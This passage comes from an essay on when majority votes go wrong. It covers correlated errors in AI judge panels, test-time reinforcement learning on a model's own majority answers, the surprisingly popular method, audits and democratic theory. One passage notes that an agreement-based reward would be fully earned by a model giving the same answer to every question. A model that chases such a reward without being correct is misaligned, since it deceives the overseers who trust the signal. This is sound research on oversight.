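The agreement shows that differences in item-level competence can account for almost the whole shortfall. It does not prove that competence follows this curve, partly because the correlation comes from the same votes. "Correlated errors" and "trick items" can be two descriptions of the same pattern. On this curve, about 28% of the items are trick items, and a very large panel of similar models would be right on 72% of items, only one percentage point more than a panel of nine.

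The judges are not quite interchangeable, although the curve treats them as if they were. The error correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. A new judge helps most if it is often right where the others are wrong. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

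The answer key can itself be wrong. If an item fools most people but not the models, the models are marked wrong, and it looks like a trick item for them. If it fools both, the models are marked right, and the shared error stays hidden. Some of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong also have no clear answer. On 22 of the 51, no answer got half of the human votes, and 36 came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most. But on just over half of the 51, the models reported a contradiction where people did not, which suggests a shared bias.

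Another of Kohli's sets comes from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice does not come from a crowd vote. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, below the 99.5% predicted for independent judges, and the correlation between errors was 0.44. The shortfall and the correlated errors therefore do not depend on treating a crowd's majority as the truth.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

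When a question has more than two options, judges who are wrong can choose different answers, and errors scattered in this way do little harm to a vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used two datasets, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in the first dataset and 60% in the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

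Suppose that 40% of models answer a four-option question correctly. If the rest spread evenly over the three wrong answers, two models that are both wrong agree one third of the time, and the right answer wins if many models vote. If the wrong answers instead attract 45%, 10% and 5% of the models, two wrong models agree about 60% of the time, and the most popular wrong answer wins. The average agreement rate of 60% found by Kim and colleagues shows that errors gather on particular answers often enough to make trick items possible, even if chance alone would lead few models to each wrong option. It does not show how many questions were trick items, because the rate covers only cases where both models were wrong.

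More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One explanation is that better models no longer make scattered mistakes but still choose the same tempting wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Either way, replacing a panel's weaker members with stronger ones may raise its accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to outvote.

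Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge tended to score weaker models too high because it counted shared mistakes as correct, including those on trick items.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the items, and the paper presents this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. The evidence is weak, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

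Forecasts can show a similar dependence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier work typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The human figures also come from a different study, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

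### Training a model on its own majority

In the experiments so far, a wrong majority affects one verdict, but it can do more damage if the model then learns from it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

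Suppose, as an invented example, that each round of training doubles the odds of the majority's answer on a two-option item. If competence starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.75 after one round and 0.86 after two. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.25 and then 0.14, as long as the wrong answer wins the vote each time. With 64 answers at a competence of 0.4, the wrong answer wins about 95% of the time. If training on one item had no effect on the others, competence would approach 1 on easy items and 0 on trick items as training continued. A single answer from the trained model would then be about as accurate as a majority vote over very many answers from the original model.

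Zuo and colleagues expected the original model's majority accuracy to be an upper limit for this reason, but the trained models exceeded it. Training on some questions must have improved a model's answers to others, including some that its majority vote had got wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

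Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a label may be wrong. The model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, or the sample may happen to favour a less likely answer. With two options, let $\alpha$ be the share of questions on which competence is below one half, and suppose that competence is always at least $\gamma$ away from one half. The share of wrong labels after $m$ answers per question then satisfies

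$$\left|\,\text{share of wrong labels}-\alpha\,\right|\le e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $m$ grows, but $\alpha$, which here is 1 minus the limit accuracy, stays the same.

Wang and colleagues also ran the original method on five small models and six sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed before it finished in the other three. The table shows accuracy on two of the sets, MATH-500 and the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

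| Model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% | 62.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 79.5% | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% | 77.9% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% | 57.4% | 43.5% | collapsed |

Every model improved on MATH-500, but only the largest model and the mathematical one improved on MMLU-Pro. Wrong majorities may not be the only cause of the failures. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also earn the full reward, since the method rewards agreement without checking whether the answers are correct.

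The researchers closely examined one failure, that of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, which shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more correct. The majority's answers were almost always wrong. As training continued, the share of answers that agreed with the majority approached 100%, while accuracy fell from an already low 0.8% to zero.

Several proposed remedies use the size of the majority. Wang and colleagues make smaller changes to the model when its answers are divided, and their version equals or beats the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer as correct only if the agreement is strong. Both approaches help with close votes, which a new sample might reverse, but not with trick items on which the model is consistently wrong. Wang and colleagues say that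 such errors generally cannot be identified without outside information. Even unanimous verdicts can be wrong, as 29 of 319 were in Kohli's panel. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects instead that a vote discards all the minority answers, even though one of them may be right.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who include several of the method's inventors, studied a wider family of methods that reward a model for agreement or confidence. They found that accuracy first rises and then falls under all of these methods, and that the timing depends mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matches its correctness. They argue that the methods strengthen the model's existing preferences rather than give it new knowledge. But training on small, specialised sets avoided collapse even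 when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. A wrong majority label therefore does some harm on its own item but does not necessarily make the model collapse.

Evidence from outside the model can break the cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder. In the paper's method, a second model turns each solution into a short computer program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that answer's vote gets extra weight. For example, three confirmed answers that count double outvote five unconfirmed ones.

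The method scored higher than plain majority training in all 15 combinations of five small models and three sets of mathematics problems, by between 0.6 and 5.0 points. Many of these gains are within the normal variation between runs, but that would not explain why all 15 are positive. On MATH-500, the gain for one model was 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest, where wrong majorities are more common. The method requires answers that a program can check, which is often impossible for judgments such as whether one sentence contradicts another.

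## Whether votes can reveal that the majority is wrong

A vote count does not show whether competence is above or below one half. If 80 of 100 raters answer yes, the item may be an easy item with competence near 0.8 or a trick item with competence near 0.2. A vote of 8,000 to 2,000 would measure the popularity of yes more precisely, but it would not show whether yes is right. This is why Dietrich thinks competence on a problem may be as hard to know as the answer.

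Knowing how competence varies across the whole set of items helps us judge how likely a majority is to be right, but adding voters may not raise that probability. If competence is 0.8 on three quarters of the items and 0.2 on the rest, an 80–20 majority is right with probability 0.75, whether 100 or 10,000 people vote.

Adding more items does not help reveal whether the majority is wrong either. If we swap the right and wrong answers on some items in any set of two-option items, competence on those items changes from $p$ to $1-p$, but every vote stays the same. With 100 items there are $2^{100}$ possible answer keys, and the same table of votes is compatible with all of them.

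Wrong majorities would be easier to identify in a less symmetrical mixture, provided its composition was known. In the earlier set, with competence of 0.9 on 70% of items and 0.4 on 30%, large groups split about 90–10 on the easy items and 60–40 on the trick items. Someone who knew this could correct the errors by reversing every 60–40 verdict. But a set with competences of 0.9 and 0.6 would produce the same splits, and reversing its 60–40 verdicts would be a mistake. Identifying wrong majorities therefore requires either an assumption about how raters err or information besides their votes.

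### Estimating each rater's error rate

One family of methods compares raters with one another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records, even when nobody knows the facts. Its model is now a standard way to combine labels from paid annotators.

In the model, each rater $w$ has a table of probabilities $e^w[k,c]$, the chance of answering $k$ when the right answer is $c$. According to the data-labelling company Toloka's documentation, its software repeatedly uses the current tables to estimate how probable each answer is for every item, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the tables. The first guess at the answers usually comes from a plain majority vote.

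The tables depend on the rater and the right answer but not on the item. A rater therefore has the same competence on every item whose right answer is yes, and likewise on every item whose right answer is no. The model cannot represent raters who do well on most yes items and badly on a few particular ones.

If yes and no are right equally often on both kinds of item in the earlier set, with competences of 0.8 and 0.2, the votes have the same distribution as votes from a set where competence is 0.8 on every item. With enough data, the model estimates every rater's accuracy at 0.8 instead of the true 0.65, and treats the wrong verdicts on a quarter of the items as almost certainly right.

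The model can also give too little weight to the best rater. Suppose that one expert who is always right joins many ordinary raters on this set. The expert agrees with the majority on only 75% of items, while an ordinary rater agrees with it on 80%, so the model gives the expert's vote less weight. In tests on AI panels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that neither the Dawid–Skene method nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between real and independent judges.

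The model can overturn a majority when the trick items form a whole class. For example, raters who approve work too readily might say that a requirement is met with probability 0.9 when it is met and 0.7 when it is not, which makes every unmet requirement a trick item. A large group of these raters would split about 90–10 on met requirements and 70–30 on unmet ones. The model can correctly classify the 70–30 items as unmet, provided that someone has ruled out the solution with the two labels swapped. But if all the requirements were met and some were just harder to check, the model would overturn correct majorities given the same votes.

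A common extension adds the difficulty of each item. The probability that rater $i$ is right on item $j$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the rater's skill and $\beta_j$, which is always positive, is larger for easier items. For a rater with positive skill, the probability approaches one half as items get harder, but it never falls below that. A trick item with competence 0.2 therefore looks like a fairly easy item on which the majority is right. Allowing $\beta_j$ to be negative would make room for trick items, but reversing its sign and the item's right answer together would leave the fit unchanged. The votes alone could then no longer determine any item's answer.

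Weighted votes have a similar limit. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that if raters err independently given the right answer, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $x$ on questions with $K$ options is $\log\frac{(K-1)x}{1-x}$. When all raters are equally accurate, the weights are equal, so the best rule is an unweighted vote. No set of positive weights can overturn a unanimous verdict.

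The weights can also be estimated without an answer key, from how often the raters agree. On MMLU, a large set of four-option questions, this raised the accuracy of a panel of four models from 89.3% to 90.4%. On 13,886 of the questions, at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. A plain vote was right on 17.2% of these, and the weighted vote on only 24.8%. The right answer could have at most two votes on such a question, so most of the gain probably came from breaking 2–2 ties better.

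Another option is to define the right answer as whatever a very large group would say. Trick items then cannot exist, and a small group can be wrong only because it is unrepresentative. Kohli's answer key, based on 100 people's labels, is close to this definition. The definition may suit questions about how people ordinarily understand a sentence, but it does not suit medical diagnoses or criminal verdicts, where the facts do not depend on anyone's opinion.

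### Asking raters to predict the vote

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, add information by asking each person a second question. Their *surprisingly popular* method has three steps:

1. Each rater answers the question and predicts what share of the other raters will choose each answer.
2. The organiser calculates each answer's actual share of the vote and the average of all the predictions for it.
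3. With two options, the group adopts the answer whose actual share is higher than its predicted share.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say "yes" because Philadelphia is large and famous. McCoy told Knowledge at Wharton that about 33% of a group of MIT students answered "no", while the group predicted, on average, that 23% would. Support for "no" was ten points higher than predicted, so the method selects "no" despite the two-to-one majority for "yes".

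*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with the 80–20 split from the start of this discussion. The 80% who say yes expect 95% of people to agree with them. The 20% who correctly say no expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.80=0.92$, which is more than the actual 0.80, so the method selects no. If the votes were the same but yes voters had expected only 70% to say yes and no voters 55%, the average would have been 0.67, which is less than 0.80, and the method would have selected yes.

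### Why the predictions can help

Prelec and colleagues explain the idea with two possible worlds. Suppose that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would if it were not. People know both figures but are unsure which world they live in, so they predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, below nearly every prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular, meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted.

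In general, let $q$ be the share of people who give the right answer, and let $q'$ be the share who would give the same answer if it were wrong. A rater who thinks this answer is right with probability $w$ predicts that its share will be

$$wq+(1-w)q'=q-(1-w)(q-q').$$

If $q$ is greater than $q'$, every rater who is not certain of the right answer underestimates its support. Prelec and colleagues proved that $q$ is greater than $q'$ when raters reason ideally, know how likely each piece of evidence is in each world, and have evidence that is independent given the right answer.

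The jury theorem requires $q$ to exceed one half. In the Philadelphia example, $q$ is only 0.4, but it still exceeds $q'$, which is 0.1. Since $1-q'$ is the group's competence in the other world, $q>q'$ means that its average competence across the two worlds is above one half. That is enough for this method, but not for a majority vote. However, the method also requires raters to be able to predict how people would vote in both worlds.

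Confidence ratings cannot replace the predictions. Koriat found that confidence tends to follow the popular answer, and Prelec and colleagues showed that it can be uninformative even among ideal reasoners. They constructed two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite right answers. One asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
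|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |

The method still works if people reason imperfectly and predict only the vote in the world they think more likely. People who have no idea what to predict may predict an even split, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. If everyone did so, the method would give the same result as a majority vote.

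A more serious problem arises when the minority is wrong and the majority underestimates its size. Suppose that 10% of raters believe that the Moon landings were faked and correctly predict that 10% will say so. The other 90% predict only 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, below the actual 10%, so the false answer is surprisingly popular. The method also cannot correct for evidence that misleads everyone. Prelec and colleagues say that it finds the best answer given the available evidence, but that answer may still be wrong.

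### Tests with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three groups judged statements about the capitals of the 50 American states, and another group answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Dermatologists classified 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students each estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where people also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

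The artworks show how the surprisingly popular method corrects a shared bias. Most people know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to price an unfamiliar one above $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it high enough, but the professionals' majority vote had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

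The method reduced errors by 48% on the state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, although the majority in pilot tests had been wrong on 39 of the 80 general-knowledge questions. One reason is that the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of those questions, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are this close to 50%, the method usually selects the majority answer.

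The items were not a random sample of the questions that groups face. Each statement about a state named its largest city as the capital, which invites mistakes wherever the capital is a smaller city. The share of such trick items matters because the method can also overturn the majority when it is right. Suppose that it corrects half the trick items but wrongly overturns the majority on 5% of the easy ones. If 40% of items are tricky, errors fall from 40% to 23%. If only 5% are tricky, errors rise from 5% to about 7%. At these rates, the method helps only when trick items make up more than about 9% of the set. Koriat's less selective sets suggest a share close to that threshold, about one in ten.

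*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method in three preregistered studies, in which participants predicted American football games, the 2018 midterm elections and basketball games.

| Events | Raters | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
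| 216 football games | Top fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 election races | High scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did best when the raters had demonstrated their knowledge, but its advantage was small. Among high scorers on the political test, it got 3.5 more races right out of 110, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among self-described experts, it got six fewer right. The method probably did worse on predictions than on factual questions because nobody knows next week's football results in the way that some people know Harrisburg is a capital. Minorities in these studies had opinions about the outcome but seldom had decisive information.

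### Tests with AI models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models answered 335 yes-or-no questions on general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times and, in separate prompts, predicted what percentage of language models would say yes. None of the five voting rules they tried consistently beat a single answer. On the questions about future events, every rule did about as well as chance.

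On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Majority votes by the individual models were right on only 9% to 29% of the same questions, so reversing those votes would have worked about as well. On the other question sets, reversing the surprisingly popular answer gave roughly chance results. Someone without the answers could not have known which set to reverse the answers on.

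The method depends on a minority who know the answer and expect to be outvoted. Repeated answers from one model do not provide such a minority, because a correct answer does not come from a better-informed rater. The comparison then mainly measures how well the model predicts votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found, as Koriat had with people, that the models were much better at predicting the vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. They suggest using these predictions to flag risky questions for checking, rather than to choose answers.

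Ai and colleagues used a version of the surprisingly popular method that needs no extra question. It estimates the predictions from how often the models' answers coincide over a whole set of questions. They proved that, under their assumptions, this version does worse on average than a majority vote and an inverse version does better. In one of their examples, two raters are always right and two answer by coin toss. When both coin tosses give the wrong answer, the vote is tied at 2–2. Because the two reliable raters always agree, each one's vote strongly predicts the other's. The right answer's predicted total is therefore 2.33 votes, more than the two it receives, so the method selects the wrong answer. The inverse method rewards this kind of agreement and is always right here.

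This does not show that inverting the method would correct trick items. The theorem assumes that every rater is at least as good as chance and that raters' errors are independent given the right answer, so it excludes the shared mistakes on particular items that the original method was meant to correct. Two raters may agree because they are skilled, as in the example, or because they share a misconception.

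Shuo Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), tested the surprisingly popular rule and several related scoring rules with four models on 871 code-review items. All the rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but they reduced calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32%. Predictions of other raters' answers may therefore help to judge how far to trust a verdict even when they do not improve it. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) applies a variant of the method to three models that mark student work, but treats the results as exploratory.

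### Checking a sample against known answers

The most direct way to find out how often the majority is wrong is to audit a random sample of the items the group votes on, establishing the right answers by some other means and counting the majority's wrong verdicts.

If the majority is wrong on a share $\theta$ of all items, an audit of 300 finds no errors with probability $(1-\theta)^{300}$. At $\theta=0.01$ this is 0.049. An audit with no errors therefore puts the share of wrong majorities below about 1% with 95% confidence. The exact bound is

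$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099.$$

When an audit finds no errors, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of items, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. One error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. Small audits are much less informative. Liu reports a separate check in which all 27 sessions succeeded, which shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 89.5%.

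The bound applies to the group size in the audit. If competence is 0.6 on every item, an audit of verdicts by groups of 1,001 raters will almost certainly find no errors, but groups of three will be wrong 35% of the time. Moving to a larger group is safer, since if the audited group's overall error rate is at most 1%, a larger group from the same pool has an error rate below 2%. An odd-sized group of any size with independent votes is wrong more than half the time on a two-option trick item, so trick items must make up less than 2% of the set. Adding raters reduces errors on the other items.

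A new pool of raters needs a new audit, because the most common answer can be wrong much more often in one pool than in another. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on 128 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and found that each model's most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 75.8% of them, depending on the model.

The bound also applies only to the kind of item that the auditor sampled. Items with known answers may differ from the rest. For example, Prelec and colleagues knew which skin lesions were malignant because doctors had biopsied all of them. An auditor who checked only such lesions would learn little about those that doctors had thought harmless and never tested. Even a random audit can miss a small class of items that the majority always gets wrong. If one item in 200 belongs to such a class, a random audit of 300 items will include none of them 22% of the time.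 An auditor who suspects that such a class exists should sample it separately.

### Why agreement cannot replace an audit

An audit is still needed when raters nearly always agree, because they can agree on wrong answers. Suppose competence is 0.95 on every item in one set, while in another it is 0.95 on 90% of items and 0.05 on the other 10%. Two raters agree with probability $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$ on every item in both sets, so no statistic based only on how often raters agree can distinguish the sets. Yet the majority vote of a large group is almost always right on the first set and wrong on about a tenth of the second.

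Models can agree even when no answer is correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement can still be useful evidence if the raters tend to make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models was better for choosing among candidate solutions than agreement between one model's own answers. With DeepSeek-V3.2 supplying the candidates, the gain was 6.6 percentage points on GPQA's science questions and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro. The paper also estimates the rate of shared errors that consensus cannot remove, which is about 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That rate would probably differ on other questions, and measuring it requires known answers.

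Agreement among raters is more useful when an auditor has checked how often the majority is correct at each level of agreement. If the majority is wrong on 30 of 300 randomly drawn items with splits near 80–20, it has about a 10% chance of being wrong on a new item from the same source with a similar split. The auditor still cannot tell from the split which new items the majority got wrong, but should usually keep the majority's answer.

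Sometimes the audit will support reversing the majority verdict. In the set with competences of 0.9 and 0.4, a group of 101 raters is right on 70.6% of items. An audit would show that verdicts with majorities near 60% are nearly always wrong and those near 90% are nearly always right. Reversing every verdict with a majority below 75% would then raise accuracy to about 99%. If the competences were 0.9 and 0.6, the group would produce the same splits, but the audit would show that both kinds of verdict were reliable, so none should be reversed.

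## What trick items do to the case for trusting majorities

An audit can show how often a majority is wrong if someone can establish the right answers by other means. This is often possible for data labels but seldom for political decisions. Defenders of majority rule who rely on the jury theorem therefore have to argue that voters are competent on the questions they face, and stronger claims about majorities require more competent voters.

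### A strong claim and a weak one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "infallibility hypothesis" for the strong claim that very large groups are almost never wrong, and "increasing-reliability hypothesis" for the weaker claim that large groups make mistakes but do better than small groups or individuals. It considers the infallibility hypothesis untenable for nearly all realistic decisions.

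According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, if 100,000 independent voters are each right with probability 0.51, their majority is right with probability 0.99999999987, or wrong in about one of every eight billion majority decisions. But if each voter's competence on the question is 0.49, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The strong claim that large majorities are nearly infallible therefore requires competence above one half on every item the group decides, and is refuted by a single trick item on which competence falls below one half.

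The weak claim holds under weaker conditions. If it means that adding raters never lowers overall accuracy, tendency to competence is enough. If it means only that a very large group beats one rater, the gains on easy items just have to exceed the losses on trick items. Replacing one rater with a very large majority raises the chance of a right answer by $1-p$ on an easy item with competence $p$ and lowers it by $p$ on a trick item with competence $p$. Even this version of the weak claim fails in the earlier 70/30 set, where a very large majority is less accurate than one rater.

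### Defending majorities that make mistakes

Dietrich and Spiekermann give up the claim that large groups are nearly infallible, but they still think it is better to listen to many people than to few. They point out that in Condorcet's theorem, education hardly affects a large electorate's accuracy, because the majority is almost certain to be right even if voters are only slightly better than chance. In their version, the share of problems that voters find easy sets an upper limit on the group's accuracy, and education and discussion can raise that limit by making more problems easy.

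In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann reinterpret independence and competence so that jury theorems apply more widely, then ask which combination of political institutions makes the best use of a democracy's ability to find the truth. Democratic Audit's review, *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy by Robert E. Goodin and Kai Spiekermann* (2020), adds that their argument depends on voters being competent, independent and sincere (voting for what they believe is right) in practice.

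A defender of majority rule can also reply that people choose a voting rule before they know which questions will come up, so they should judge it over all the decisions it will make. The defender can add that if nobody can recognise the trick items in advance, a rule that is right 75% of the time is better than one that is right 65% of the time, even if its mistakes are more predictable.

The other reply is that a smaller group may be wrong about the same items. The economists in Dietrich and Spiekermann's recession example were experts, but they still shared the misleading data. This reply is strongest when almost everyone is wrong. If competence is 0.05, a very large majority is only five percentage points less likely to be right than one rater. If competence is 0.45, the difference is 45 points, because the majority overrules a large minority who had the right answer. The reply also compares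 the majority with people drawn from the same pool, and a small group chosen for its knowledge of the question might do much better.

*Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012) bases the case for democracy on cognitive diversity, the different ways people represent and interpret problems. One voter might judge presidential candidates by their competence on social issues and another by their competence on economic issues. When one is wrong, the other is then more likely to be right. This argument can work for a group of three, unlike Condorcet's.

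Suppose each of three raters is wrong on a different third of the items. Each is right only two thirds of the time, but two of the three are right on every item, so the majority is never wrong. Diversity helps here by spreading the errors so evenly that there are no trick items. Errors in a large group cannot be this negatively correlated, because the average correlation between $n$ raters' errors cannot be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, which is $-0.5$ for three raters but only $-0.01$ for 101. Landemore makes the related point that voters may use only a few considerations, however many voters there are.

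Part of the mathematical support for this view comes from Scott Page's work on numerical predictions. If $s_i$ is person $i$'s prediction, $\bar s$ the group's mean and $\theta$ the true value, then

$$(\bar s-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2.$$

The group's squared error, on the left-hand side, equals the average member's squared error minus a measure of how much the predictions differ. The mean prediction is therefore never worse than the average member by this standard, even on a question that misleads most people.

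The squared error of the mean vote is never larger than the voters' average squared error, but the squared error of a majority vote can be. If a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, the true value is 1. When 40% of voters are right, the mean vote is 0.4 and its squared error is 0.36, which is below the voters' average of 0.60. A majority vote rounds the 0.4 down to 0, which raises the squared error to 1.

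Landemore accepts that if citizens share prejudices or other systematic biases, majority rule will amplify them and may do worse than one randomly chosen citizen. But she argues that the worst case requires both poor individual judgment and little diversity, and that this combination is implausible if voters are minimally sophisticated and live in a liberal society that encourages dissent. This is a reasonable argument that trick items are a minority of political questions. It is a less convincing defence of any particular verdict, because people who disagree about most things can still share a misconception about one of them.

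### Can we presume that voters are competent?

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008) defends democracy partly by its ability to make good decisions, but rejects the jury theorem as a basis for that defence. Estlund objects to the assumption that voters do better than chance, and does not think that a lack of independence has been shown to be the problem. Prejudice and factual errors can easily make people less accurate than a coin flip, especially on matters contested enough to need a vote. Democrats and Republicans in Congress often vote against each other. If they always did, and one party were right 60% of the time, the other would be right only 40% of the time.

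Estlund also objects that what counts as chance depends on the question's wording. Several blind men each touch a different part of an elephant and are asked whether it is an elephant. A coin toss would be right half the time. But "no" covers every other animal, and each man has felt only one part, so each may sensibly answer "no", making the majority wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem. If a climate panel votes on whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, its members will probably reject that figure even if it is correct. Their competence is low when the claim is true, but their average competence remains high because such specific claims are rarely true and their competence is high when the claim is false.

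Raters who look for rare faults in AI answers can have the same difficulty. Suppose that 5% of the answers are faulty, and that each rater notices a warning sign in 80% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. When a rater notices a sign, the answer is faulty only about 30% of the time. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore call every answer sound. That rater is right 95% of the time but never reports a fault, and a large panel of such raters does no better.

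If the organiser instead asks raters to report every warning sign, and treats each report as a vote for "faulty", individual accuracy falls to 89.5%. But if raters notice signs independently, the majority vote of 25 raters is right on almost every answer, faulty or sound. The new question lowers average competence but removes the trick items. It would help less if some faults were invisible to nearly everyone, or some sound answers looked faulty to nearly everyone.

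These arguments show that nobody can assume competence without evidence, but not that voters are usually incompetent. Evidence that voters did well on similar questions would partly answer Estlund, as would an audit. The weak claim also holds despite some incompetence. But tendency to competence is an assumption about how often voters are misled, so it needs evidence too.

Goodin and Estlund suggest using the size of the majority to judge which of the two competences that fit a vote is more believable. A 70–30 vote fits a competence of either 0.70 or 0.30, and someone inclined to be charitable to fellow citizens may find 0.30 hard to believe and trust the majority. A 50.1–49.9 vote fits either 0.501 or 0.499, which are almost equally believable, so even a charitable observer should be less confident. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, both majorities are almost equally conclusive in a very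 large electorate.

Goodin and Estlund also describe when to be suspicious of a large majority. If 90% of voters support one side of a racially charged issue and 90% of the electorate is white, the vote may reflect race rather than knowledge. Another example is the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised American military action in Vietnam and which only two senators opposed. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that senators were either 98% or 2% reliable, and conclude that they all relied on the same fabrications by President Johnson. But very low competence is believable if the false information is treated as part of the item, because nearly everyone who trusts the same false report will reach the same wrong conclusion. In such cases, a larger majority is no reason for greater trust.

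### When some mistakes matter more than others

Overall accuracy counts every item equally. Suppose raters judge whether each of 1,000 AI answers is acceptable. Their competence is 0.85 on 950 routine answers. On the other 50, such as advice on drug doses, a mistake could seriously harm someone, and the raters' competence is 0.35, perhaps because the dangerous answers sound expert.

Overall accuracy rises from 82.5% with one rater per answer to about 95% with 25. But accuracy on the grave answers falls from 35% to about 6%. The table gives the expected number of mistakes, and its last three columns show the total when a grave mistake counts as much as one, five or 20 routine mistakes.

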